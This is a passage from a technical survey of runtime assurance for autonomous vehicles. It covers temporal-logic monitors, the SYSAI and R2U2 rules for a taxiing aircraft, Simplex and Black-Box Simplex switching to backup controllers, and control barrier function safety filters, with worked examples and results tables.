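A monitor usually has to apply a rule before all the measurements have arrived. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest robustness that any continuation of the record could produce. For the separations above, the lowest possible value is −30 m until the last reading arrives, because the aircraft could still collide.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
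|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation (m) | 41 | 37 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 36 |
| Highest possible robustness (m) | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest possible robustness (m) | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | 2 |

The monitor reports "true" once the lowest possible value is above zero, "false" once the highest is below zero, and "not yet known" until then. In this example it can report "true" only after five seconds, but a reading of 28 m at three seconds would have made it report "false" immediately.

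Computing these intervals takes longer than computing a true-or-false verdict. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) timed both on a laptop in *MSTLO*, using a rule with one time window inside another. The intervals took about 470 microseconds per measurement, compared with 0.27 microseconds for a monitor that reports only true or false, as early as it can. Both are fast enough for a vehicle that checks its rules ten times a second, though a small onboard computer with many rules has less time to spare.

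For some rules, a monitor can never return one of the two definite verdicts, true or false. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) define the verdict as true if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the rule, and false if every continuation violates it. "The aircraft never leaves the runway" is a safety property in their sense. One excursion refutes it, but no finite record confirms it, because the aircraft could still leave the runway later. "The aircraft eventually reaches the end of the runway" is confirmed when the aircraft gets there, but no delay refutes it, because the aircraft could still arrive later.

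Without its time limit, the pipeline rule makes a monitor useless, because the verdict is "not yet known" after every possible record. If the pipeline is out of view, the vehicle may still find it, and if the pipeline is in view, the vehicle may later lose it for good. With the one-minute limit, losing the pipeline once for more than a minute refutes the rule. If the rule also covers only a mission of fixed length, the monitor can confirm it shortly after the mission ends.

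If a monitor has raised no alarm, that does not show that a safety rule will continue to hold. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that some logics give the verdict "presumably true" to a safety rule that has not yet been broken. This verdict does not remove the uncertainty about whether the rule will be broken later.

Engineers can also word a rule so that it refers only to the past, for example "the pipeline was in sight at some point in the last minute". The monitor can then check the rule at every moment from recorded data. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that converts rules with deadlines into this form, in a logic that can express more than signal temporal logic. The verdict still comes no earlier than the deadline, so the deadline has to leave the vehicle enough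 time to respond.

### SYSAI and R2U2 on the runway

He and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and Boeing applied such rules to a centreline tracker built like TaxiNet. They combined SYSAI, a statistical analysis that looks for safety boundaries in simulation before the aircraft operates, with R2U2, a monitor that evaluates temporal-logic formulas on board.

SYSAI starts with a set of simulated taxi runs and fits a statistical model that predicts the largest cross-track error from the aircraft's starting position and heading. Each run down the runway takes about three minutes, so SYSAI then chooses further starting points where a run would improve the model most, favouring those near the boundary between success and failure. This produces a region of starting positions and headings from which the aircraft should stay within a given error limit. R2U2 stores the region as a simple shape,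 such as an ellipse, so that checking it is quick.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a version in which R2U2 reads its signals once a second and controls a switch modelled on the ASTM standard. The aircraft carries two neural networks trained for the same task. If the active network breaks a rule, R2U2 checks whether the other one suits the present conditions. The switch selects a trusted fallback only if neither network is suitable. The 2022 work suggests fallbacks ranging from dead reckoning to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

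The rules cover much more than the aircraft's position:

| Kind of rule | Examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The aircraft is on the correct runway. It starts inside the region that SYSAI found. Near the right edge, it does not point further right for more than 10 s. | Safety risk analysis |
| Performance | The aircraft reaches the end of the runway in reasonable time and does not weave. The network's estimates neither freeze nor jump. | System and design requirements |
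| Operating conditions | The local time is between 9:00 and 14:30. The runway is on an approved list. There is little fog. | System and design requirements |
| Failures | The camera works. The image is neither too dark nor too bright. No dirt covers a sensitive part of the lens for long. | Analysis of possible faults and their effects |

The dirt rule addresses a failure that Fremont's team did not simulate. SYSAI placed a black square at different positions in the camera image. Most positions did no harm, but a square near the horizon or the front wheel could make the tracker fail. R2U2 therefore compares any detected obstruction with a map of these areas, to avoid shutting the network down for every speck. One of the two networks performed better overall but failed with dirt in certain places. The other was less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt, so the switch selects it when dirt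 appears in those places.

Several of the safety rules use the network's own estimates of cross-track and heading error, so when the shadow makes the network place the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline, the right-edge rule raises no alarm. The system has satellite navigation, but the listed rules use it only for the starting position and for speed along the runway. The time-of-day rule would protect the aircraft from this failure.

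He and Schumann allow short violations because the monitor would otherwise raise too many false alarms. But at 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10° to the right drifts 8.7 m sideways in the ten seconds that the right-edge rule permits. The threshold therefore has to lie inside the edge by at least that distance plus the distance needed for braking.

Both papers show that engineers can derive a detailed set of rules from simulation and check it on board, but they don't show that the rules make the aircraft safer. They report how the tracker performs under different conditions, but not how often the monitor caught a failure or raised a false alarm.

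Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, directly address the network's errors. On a version of TaxiNet reduced to 16 states, they use labelled data to measure how often the network reports each state when the true state is a different one, and put a confidence interval around each rate. As the aircraft moves, their monitor keeps a range of probabilities for its true state that is consistent with all the network's reports so far. It permits an action only if the probability that the action is acceptable meets a chosen threshold across the whole range.

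This provides a guarantee that the rules in R2U2 lack, but the guarantee weakens quickly with time. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 0.99, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps is only about 37%. The guarantee also assumes that the error rates in service lie within the measured intervals, and a shadow that was absent from the data could push them outside those intervals.

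### Thresholds and operating conditions

A threshold can come from a requirement, as Boeing's 1.5 m did, or from an analysis of what the system can achieve. He et al. tried several limits on the cross-track error. Almost no simulated runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet (9.1 m), about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. They point out that a large limit lets runs count as successes even if the aircraft leaves the runway. The simulations can therefore show whether the tracker can keep to a limit, but the limit itself has to come from the runway's width and the distance the aircraft needs to recover.

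Operating conditions become rules in a similar way. The network was trained on images taken at 9:00, and with a limit of 40 feet the 2022 analysis found satisfactory results only between about 9:00 and 13:00. The causes were again poor early light and the aircraft's shadow. The assumption that the system works in daylight therefore became a rule about the time of day. The later rule still permits operation until 14:30, although He and Schumann report that performance drops after 14:00. Time of day is also only a proxy for lighting, since the shadow at a given hour changes with the season. A rule about the image itself would be closer to the real assumption, but someone would have to work out how to measure the relevant properties of the image.

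Operators can also loosen thresholds after the vehicle enters service. Denney and Pai describe an airport that allows larger deviations and later interventions to get aircraft off the runway sooner. In their worked example, which uses invented figures, the estimated probability of a runway excursion rises from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ after one such change and to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ after another. The risk is then fifteen times the approved level, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai recommend still counting violations of the original rule after operators relax it, because otherwise the record would not show the change.

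### Hazards nobody wrote down

The main objection to this approach is that a monitor catches only the hazards somebody wrote down. Tsai and Hariri (2026) demonstrated this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* by injecting faults into the high-level commands of a simulated car, so that it skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or wasted the fuel it needed to finish. Three monitors that checked only driving safety, such as distance to other cars, detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. The car completed between 40% and 48% of its missions with these monitors, compared with 44% without any.

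Tsai and Hariri then added rules about checkpoints, restricted areas and fuel. A monitor that applied them to the predicted future detected faults in 59% of runs and raised mission success to 73%. A monitor that applied mission rules only to the present state detected faults in 41% of runs but left mission success at 44%, because it usually acted too late. However, the new rules covered the same three kinds of fault that the experiment injected. The result shows how much missing rules can reduce mission success, but not how to find them.

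The usual response is to search for hazards systematically and monitor the assumptions behind the search. He and Schumann derive their failure rules from two standard methods. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from the ways each part can fail. Denney and Pai also monitor assumptions. In their safety case, the risk is acceptable if each protective measure works as often as assumed and each initiating event is as rare as assumed. They track each assumption with a measured indicator that has a threshold. For example, one assumption might be that the system fails to disengage a faulty network at most twice in ten taxi operations. A third failure in those ten would show that something is wrong, even if nobody had foreseen the reason. Statistical monitors apply the same idea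 to individual inputs by comparing camera images with the training data.

A rule about a known accident can still catch it when the cause is one that nobody foresaw. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, a 2022 study of the taxiing network, found that the network mistook another runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. This could happen while the rules about time of day, fog and the lens were all satisfied. A limit on cross-track error would catch it, provided that the position came from a source other than the network. Indicators that count events over many operations come too late to help the first aircraft that meets the problem.

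The reply is much weaker if the harm itself is missing from the list. In Tsai and Hariri's tests, the car could skip a checkpoint in ordinary traffic with every sensor working, so monitors checking those assumptions would not have raised an alarm. Only a better hazard analysis could have supplied the missing rule, and no test shows when such an analysis is complete.

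## Switching to a backup controller

A safe set protects a vehicle only if software acts on it in time. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module does this by choosing between the primary and backup controllers at every control cycle, often ten or twenty times a second.

### One cycle of the decision module

As with the taxiing aircraft, the decision module predicts where a proposed command would lead, then either passes the command or substitutes the backup controller's. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, the module predicts the vehicle's state at the next check and tests whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there. The test uses either a safe set computed beforehand or a simulation of the backup manoeuvre.

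The module tests the predicted state because a vehicle that is safe now may be beyond recovery at the next step. Hobbs and colleagues simulate this for the vehicle and the wall, with a check every 0.1 s and a primary controller that always accelerates towards the wall at full power. The vehicle starts from rest at −1.75. After 1.3 s it has a speed of 1.3 and is 0.905 from the wall, so the safety margin *h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² is 0.12. Another 0.1 s of acceleration would reduce *h* to −0.42, and the vehicle could no longer stop before the wall. The decision module therefore rejects the command and brakes, and the vehicle stops after a further 0.845, just short of the wall.

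A simpler decision module makes no prediction. It switches to the backup when the present safety margin falls to a threshold *ε* or below:

*h*(*x*) ≤ *ε*.

The formula in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues reverses the inequality, which would run the backup everywhere except near the boundary. Their text describes activating the backup near the boundary, as in the rule above.

The threshold must be at least as large as the largest possible fall in *h* between two checks. When the vehicle accelerates towards the wall for 0.1 s, *h* falls by 0.42 if the starting speed is 1 and by 1.62 if it is 4. A fixed threshold large enough for the higher speed makes the module intervene too early at the lower speed. Predicting the next state avoids this but requires a model of how the vehicle responds to the primary controller's command.

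### Allowing for delay

Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop. Suppose the checks are 0.1 s apart, so the car may cross the boundary just after one of them, and the brakes take another 0.1 s to act. The car travels 3 m during these two delays, so the decision module has to switch while the obstacle is still at least 21.75 m away. For any speed *v*, the safety margin in metres is

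*h* = gap − *v*²/12 − 0.2*v*.

This calculation assumes the car holds its speed during the delays. If the primary controller is accelerating at 3 m/s² during them, the car reaches 15.6 m/s before the brakes act and needs about 23.3 m in total. The margin therefore has to allow for the worst command the primary controller could give during the delays.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used a margin of this kind to avoid running a prediction on board. Their robot delivers parcels on a pavement 2 m wide and must stay within 1 m of a planned path. The primary controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the backup steers towards a point on the path 1 m ahead. In simulations that started inside the backup's safe set, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. The robot can move up to 0.05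 m between checks, so they subtracted that distance and set the limit at 0.631 m.

### Why safety persists from one check to the next

The proof that switching keeps the vehicle safe is by induction over the checks. Let *S* be a safe set that is forward invariant under the backup controller, and suppose the vehicle is in *S* at one check. If the predicted state is in *S*, the module passes the command and the vehicle reaches that state. If the predicted state is outside *S*, the backup controller takes over and its command keeps the vehicle in *S*. In both cases the vehicle is in *S* at the next check, where the same argument applies. Every state in *S* obeys the safety rules, so the vehicle never breaks them.

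The argument places no condition on the primary controller, but it does need several other things to be true:

- The vehicle is inside *S* when the system starts.
- The module knows the true state, and its model predicts the next state correctly. With disturbances, every state that the vehicle might reach has to be in *S*.
- The backup controller keeps the vehicle in *S* using commands that the actuators can deliver.
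- The check finishes before the next command is due, and the decision module and the switch themselves work.
- The safety rules cover the hazard, and the vehicle does not break a rule between two checks.

The delivery robot shows how the assumption about the backup can fail. Jäger and colleagues based the backup's safe set on 1,190,700 simulated runs along random paths. When they tested the robot on a square course in a more realistic simulator, it strayed up to 0.936 m from the path, which was within the 1 m limit but more than the 0.681 m maximum the analysis had predicted. They attribute the difference to the course's sharp corners, which created situations that the random paths had not covered.

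Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller that also steers the vehicle back towards the safe set from just outside it. The proof does not require this, but it helps if a gust or modelling error takes the vehicle outside the set.

### Racing cars with an unverified backup

In an early study from 2022, Musau and colleagues tested switching on small racing cars when some of these assumptions did not hold. They combined their onboard reachability monitor with three primary controllers. The first followed a fixed path along the centre of the track, the second steered towards the widest gap, and the third was a neural network that steered from camera images. The network had learned to imitate a path follower on a track without obstacles. The backup was a slower gap follower, limited to 0.3 m/s, that stopped if an obstacle came within 0.5 m.

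The simulations tested each controller at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles, and with two different numbers of opposing cars. Each combination had five one-minute runs with the monitor and five without it, so each controller had 60 runs of each kind.

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
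| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The monitor eliminated the path follower's collisions and prevented most of the neural network's, but the gap follower had more collisions with the monitor running than without it. The gap follower's ten collisions with the monitor running all happened at 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of opponents, a setting in which it had never crashed without the monitor. The monitor classified only about 17% of the gap follower's commands as safe in that setting, so the backup controller must have been driving most of the time.

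The proof does not apply to this design because nobody had verified the backup controller, and because the monitor tested whether the primary controller's command, held fixed, would avoid a collision for the next second. A car can pass that test and still reach a state from which the backup cannot recover. Musau and colleagues eliminated collisions in later runs by making the monitor check much further ahead, but the backup then drove considerably more of the time.

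The monitor was fast enough to run on the car's small onboard computer. It had 25 ms of each 50 ms control period and repeated its calculation with a finer time step as long as time remained. It took about 10 ms on average and missed at most 0.03% of its deadlines. With a 10 ms limit, it missed up to 1.6%.

Uncertainty about the car's dynamics was a bigger problem, because it enlarges the reachable set and so triggers more switches. With exact parameters, the neural network drove 80% of the time in simulation. This fell to 38% when the monitor allowed for errors of 45% in the parameters, and to 2% when the monitor also had to rely on the car's own estimate of its position.

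### Black-Box Simplex

It is difficult to verify a backup controller in advance if it is itself a neural network or solves an optimization problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to do so. Their decision module checks each plan that the backup controller produces, and keeps the last plan that passed. A cycle runs as follows:

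1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to it, which together form a plan for reaching safety after that first command.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. The sequence passes if the vehicle obeys every rule along the way and would continue to do so if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one, and the vehicle carries out its first command, which is the primary controller's. If it fails or the check takes too long, the vehicle carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

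Suppose a car's primary controller proposes to accelerate, and the backup controller adds a plan to pull over and stop. The plan passes, so the module stores it and the car accelerates for one cycle. If the next plan would end in a collision, the car starts to carry out the stored plan. It can return to the primary controller as soon as a later plan passes.

The proof of safety is again an induction, but it concerns the stored sequence instead of a safe set. That sequence is always safe from the vehicle's present state, because the module only replaces it with another that has passed the check. The proof requires a safe sequence at the start, an accurate model, and a module that never accepts an unsafe sequence. It assumes nothing about either controller, so it holds even if the backup produces a bad plan or none at all.

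This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second property, which they call transparency. It means that the primary controller keeps control throughout, provided that the vehicle could recover from each of that controller's commands, that the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the module accepts every safe plan. A poor backup controller therefore reduces performance but not safety.

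Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulated case studies. In the first, robots standing on a circle had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers chose accelerations by optimization, and the researchers made them unreliable by stopping the optimizer early. With seven robots, the backup controller at one point proposed paths that would cross. The module rejected the plan, and the robots followed the stored one to safety. With twelve robots, the module used stored commands ten times, and all the robots reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other.

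The second case study used a detailed model of the F-16, with a decision every two seconds. The primary controller flew each aircraft straight across a circle towards the others. The backup controller consisted of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has mostly been analysed with only two aircraft at a time. Mehmood and colleagues compared Black-Box Simplex with using the neural networks directly for collision avoidance, and required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart.

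| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone diverted the aircraft much further than necessary. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

In a simulation without wind, the fifteen aircraft stayed within the 1,500-foot separation limit by only half a foot. The limit includes a large margin, since the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet, but developers of a real system would still have to show that the margin covers every disturbance. Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, one processor would take about 16 seconds to check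 a one-minute manoeuvre for fifteen aircraft, and decisions are due every two seconds. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe in the meantime, but the primary controller would rarely be in control.

Disturbances also affect a stored plan more than an ordinary backup controller, because the plan is a list of fixed commands and cannot correct for errors. In the robot study, a small uncertainty in velocity made the range of possible positions grow with every step. The module can allow for this by computing reachable sets, which took about 2 ms for seven robots with simple dynamics. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how quickly these calculations can run for more complex vehicles.

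### Handing control back

Once a backup controller has taken over, the decision module needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. In an *unlatched* design, the module keeps running the test that triggered the switch and returns control as soon as the primary controller's command passes. In a *latched* design, the backup controller stays in charge until a separate release condition is met. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this condition may be a fixed time, a particular vehicle state or a human operator's decision.

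Unlatched designs can alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chatter. This happens to the vehicle approaching the wall because its primary controller always commands full acceleration. After the first switch, the backup brakes for 1.1 s, until the speed is 0.2. Accelerating for 0.1 s would then leave *h* at 0.02, so the module passes the primary controller's command. At the next check it rejects the same command, and the vehicle brakes for 0.3 s before it accelerates again. The vehicle remains safe, since the proof holds however often the controllers alternate. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt onboard equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

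One remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, a period for which the backup controller stays in charge. The racing cars returned to the primary controller only after the monitor had judged its commands safe for 30 control periods, or 1.5 s. Jäger and colleagues used 12.45 s for the delivery robot, the longest time the backup had needed in simulation to bring the robot back to the path. This was expensive. Their results for the square course, from 30 simulated runs with each controller, were:

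| Controller | Largest distance from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Poorly trained version alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Backup alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Learned controller with switching | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Poorly trained version with switching | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Switching kept both learned controllers within the 1 m limit but left the robot hardly faster than with the backup alone. The learned controller had gained most of its speed on this course by driving in ways that the backup could not make safe. On a gently curving course, the learned controller needed little or no intervention and kept its full speed of 0.54 m/s.

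A dwell time, the minimum time a system must stay with a controller after switching to it, should apply only to the backup controller. *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (2026) analyses systems that must wait after every switch, and finds that the state can temporarily leave the set meant to contain it. If a dwell time also applied to the primary controller, the decision module could not switch to the backup when the vehicle reached the boundary during that time, and the proof of safety would fail.

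Another remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. The module switches to the backup when *h* falls to *ε*, and returns control only when *h* has risen to a higher value. The vehicle needs time to move between the thresholds, so the controllers cannot alternate arbitrarily fast. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this for a broad class of switched systems and derives the minimum time between switches from the gap between the thresholds. Unlike a fixed dwell time, hysteresis lets the primary controller return early when the vehicle recovers quickly.

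Engineers can also blend the two commands, giving the backup's more weight as the vehicle nears the boundary. This produces smoother motion, but a blend of two sensible commands may be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands may send the vehicle straight into it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that such conflicts make it hard to prove that blended control is safe, and that designers may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary to obtain a proof.

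### Choosing among several backups

The decision module can pass a command if at least one backup controller could recover from the result, so adding backups can give the primary controller more freedom. Hobbs and colleagues describe the common strategy of waiting until only one manoeuvre still works and then using it. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs a set of backups that run at different rates, so the vehicle can choose one that fits the available computing time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception and has the safe and learned parts exchange information.

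Jäger and colleagues (2026) use several backups to reduce the caution that had slowed their earlier delivery robot. The backups are versions of one path-following controller with different settings, such as speed and look-ahead distance. How well each can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a safe set for each backup in each range. They compute these sets with reachability analysis, which covers every state in a region and every curvature in a range, whereas the random paths in the earlier study covered only a sample.

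While the robot drives, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and finds the states that are safe for every curvature range the robot might meet while recovering. On a gentle stretch of path, the module can ignore the safe sets for sharp bends, which allows the primary controller more states than a single set valid for all curvatures would. The module checks whether the predicted state is safe for each backup in turn, starting with the one that recovers fastest, and stores the first backup that passes. If none passes at a later check, the last stored backup takes over.

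During recovery, the module may change to another backup, but only to a faster one. Because there are finitely many backups, it cannot switch between them endlessly. The primary controller regains control when the robot enters a small ellipse around the state in which it is on the path and pointing along it. The module shrinks this ellipse slightly to provide hysteresis. Instead of waiting 12.45 s, the module now checks whether the robot has recovered.

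Jäger and colleagues tested the design in simulation and on a physical robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. The robot stayed within 1 m of its path when they injected faults. The module also protected the robot while a neural network trained to imitate another controller controlled it. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

Predicting one control period ahead was enough when the simulated robot moved according to the equations used in the analysis. For more realistic motion, Jäger and colleagues used a second simulator to find how far ahead the module had to predict, and the physical trials gave a similar figure. The safety guarantee covers only the curvatures analysed beforehand, and it fails if the module underestimates how sharply the path will bend before the robot has recovered.

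## Correcting unsafe commands instead of switching

Switching replaces the whole command even when a small change would keep the vehicle safe, which is partly why the delivery robot became so slow. A safety filter instead changes the command as little as possible.

### The closest safe command

To correct a command, the filter needs a test for which commands are safe in the present state. Nagumo's condition gives such a test only on the boundary of the safe set, where *h* must not decrease. A filter that waited for the boundary would act too late and too abruptly. A *control barrier function* extends the test to the inside of the safe set by letting *h* decrease, but only at a limited rate:

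d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The engineer chooses the positive number *α*. The value of *h* is large far inside the safe set, so the vehicle may approach the boundary quickly. The limit tightens as *h* shrinks, and at *h* = 0 it becomes Nagumo's condition. A function *h* is a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, the actuators can deliver at least one command that satisfies the inequality.

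In each control cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem. With *u*ₚ as the proposed command, it finds the *u* that

minimizes ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh* and the actuator limits.

If the proposed command already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it unchanged. In many vehicle models the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so computing the correction is a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

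For the vehicle approaching the wall, *h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² changes at a rate of −2*x*₂(1 + *u*). With *α* = 1, the inequality is

−2*x*₂(1 + *u*) + *h* ≥ 0.

At *x*₁ = −8 and a speed of 3, *h* is 7 and the inequality becomes −6(1 + *u*) + 7 ≥ 0, so the largest allowed acceleration is about 0.17. The filter reduces a proposed acceleration of 1 to that value. At the same position and a speed of 4, *h* is zero and only full braking satisfies the inequality. The table gives the filter's output at *x*₁ = −8 for three choices of *α* when the primary controller proposes an acceleration of 1.

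| Speed | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 3.5 | −0.73 | −0.46 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A small *α* makes the filter brake the vehicle early and gently, while a large *α* makes it brake later and sharply. All three filters keep the vehicle within the same safe set.

The decision module in the earlier simulation let the vehicle accelerate from rest at −1.75 for 1.3 s before it braked. A filter with *α* = 1 would begin to reduce the acceleration after about 0.66 s, and the vehicle would then approach the wall more and more slowly. Hobbs and colleagues observed the same difference in their simulations, where filters were slightly more cautious than switching and needed more computation, but did not chatter.

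If something can push the vehicle, the inequality has to hold for every push within the assumed limit. Suppose the push can reach 0.2, as before, and the filter uses the smaller safe set −1.6*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0. At position −8 and speed 3, the filter has to brake at about 0.37 instead of allowing an acceleration of 0.17.

### When the actuators are too weak

Because *h* includes the stopping distance, full braking satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set, so the filter for the wall can always find an allowed command there. If *h* were instead −*x*₁, taken directly from the safety rule's limit on position, its rate of change would be −*x*₂. This does not contain the acceleration, so the inequality would not limit the command.

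The usual remedy is a *high-order* control barrier function, which Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, explain with a wall example of their own. They combine *h* and its rate of change into a new function, *h*₂ = d*h*/d*t* + *γ*₁*h*, and apply the barrier inequality to *h*₂ with a second constant *γ*₂. The acceleration appears in the rate of change of *h*₂, so the filter can now limit it. If both constants are 1, the limit for the vehicle approaching the wall is

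*u* ≤ −*x*₁ − 2*x*₂.

This formula does not account for how hard the vehicle can brake. At position −8 and a speed of 4, it allows the vehicle to coast, although only full braking can still prevent a collision. About 0.36 s later, it requires braking harder than the actuator limit of 1, so no available command satisfies it, and the vehicle hits the wall even if it brakes fully from then on.

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports the same failure in simulations of a quadrotor among round obstacles. The optimization problem had no solution when too little acceleration was available. Flying faster also made the filter intervene more often and more strongly. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller ready for when the filter finds no solution.

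Moon and colleagues prepare for a breach by defining a preferred boundary, such as a safe following distance, and a failsafe boundary behind it, such as the other car's bumper. If a car cuts in and the preferred distance is lost, their constraint pushes back like a spring that stiffens towards the failsafe boundary. The wall examples that motivate their design assume that actuators have no limits, so engineers would still have to check that real brakes can supply the required force.

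A *backup barrier function* accounts for actuator limits from the start. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre, as in the test for an implicit safe set, and calculates how each possible command would shift that manoeuvre. It then applies the barrier inequality to the safety margin at every point along the manoeuvre and to the requirement that the manoeuvre end in the backup set.

Starting at −8 with a speed of 3, the simulated vehicle brakes to a stop 3.5 units short of the wall. An acceleration of *u* now moves that stopping point towards the wall at 3(1 + *u*) units per second. With *α* = 1, the stopping point may approach at no more than 3.5 units per second, so *u* can be at most 0.17, as before. Full braking always satisfies this limit because it does not move the stopping point. The same is true of backup manoeuvres in general, because they keep the vehicle on a path that the simulation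 has already found safe. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to show that, with a suitable function in place of *αh*, the optimization problem has a solution everywhere in the implicit safe set.

The drawback is the amount of computation. To determine how a command shifts the manoeuvre, the filter must calculate how every state variable along the manoeuvre depends on every state variable at its start. For *n* state variables, this means integrating *n* + *n*² equations in every cycle, or 72 for an aircraft model with eight state variables. The filter must then solve a quadratic program with a constraint for each checked point. Van Wijk and colleagues add that certification rules may exclude software that solves large optimization problems in flight.

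### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* plans its own backup manoeuvre instead of relying on a fixed one. In each cycle, it searches for command sequences that satisfy every constraint and bring the vehicle into a known safe set. Of these, it picks the one whose first command is closest to the primary controller's proposal. The vehicle carries out that first command, and the filter plans again. If the search fails, the vehicle can follow the rest of the previous plan, much as in Black-Box Simplex.

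Because the filter can use any manoeuvre the vehicle can perform, it can allow states that a single backup manoeuvre would rule out. But it has to solve a larger, often nonlinear optimization problem before the next command is due. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) combines such a filter with reinforcement learning for a drifting car, and *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) combines one with other learned controllers.

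Another option is to compute the lookahead before the vehicle drives. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a filter trained on trajectories that run along the edge of the safe set. On board, the filter only has to solve a quadratic program. In a test with a real car, a human driver tried to race round an oval track, and the filter slowed the car before a bend instead of reacting at the edge. In one bend the driver steered too little, and the filter kept the car on the track. In a simulation of the same bend with the driver's own inputs, the car left the track.

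### Vehicles that stop or drift

A vehicle can keep obeying its safety rules without ever reaching its goal. Suppose a velocity-controlled robot heads for a goal directly behind a round pillar. At the pillar's edge, the filter removes the part of the commanded velocity that points into the pillar. If the robot is exactly on the line through the goal and the pillar's centre, no velocity remains and it stops permanently. If it is slightly to one side of that line, some sideways velocity remains and it slides round the pillar.

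In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse these unwanted resting points for controllers that would reach the goal without a filter. They prove that the resting points lie only on the boundary of the safe set and that changing *α* or the formula for *h* does not remove them. For motion in a plane around one obstacle of limited size, they show under mild conditions that the number of resting points is odd, so there is at least one.

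If there is only one point where the vehicle can get stuck, it is like the one at the pillar, and the slightest sideways push frees the vehicle. If there are three, one of them attracts vehicles from all around it. Mestres and colleagues give an example of a nonconvex obstacle that creates such an attracting point whichever controller guides the vehicle to its goal. They also find that a vehicle moving in three dimensions can circle endlessly on the surface of a spherical obstacle. In a plane, a large enough *α* rules out endless loops, but it also makes the filter correct later and more sharply.

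A filter can also enforce its constraint while another part of the vehicle's state grows without limit. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show this in *When are safety filters safe?* with a pole balanced on a moving cart. The filter keeps the pole within 60° of upright, but the cart drifts further and further away.

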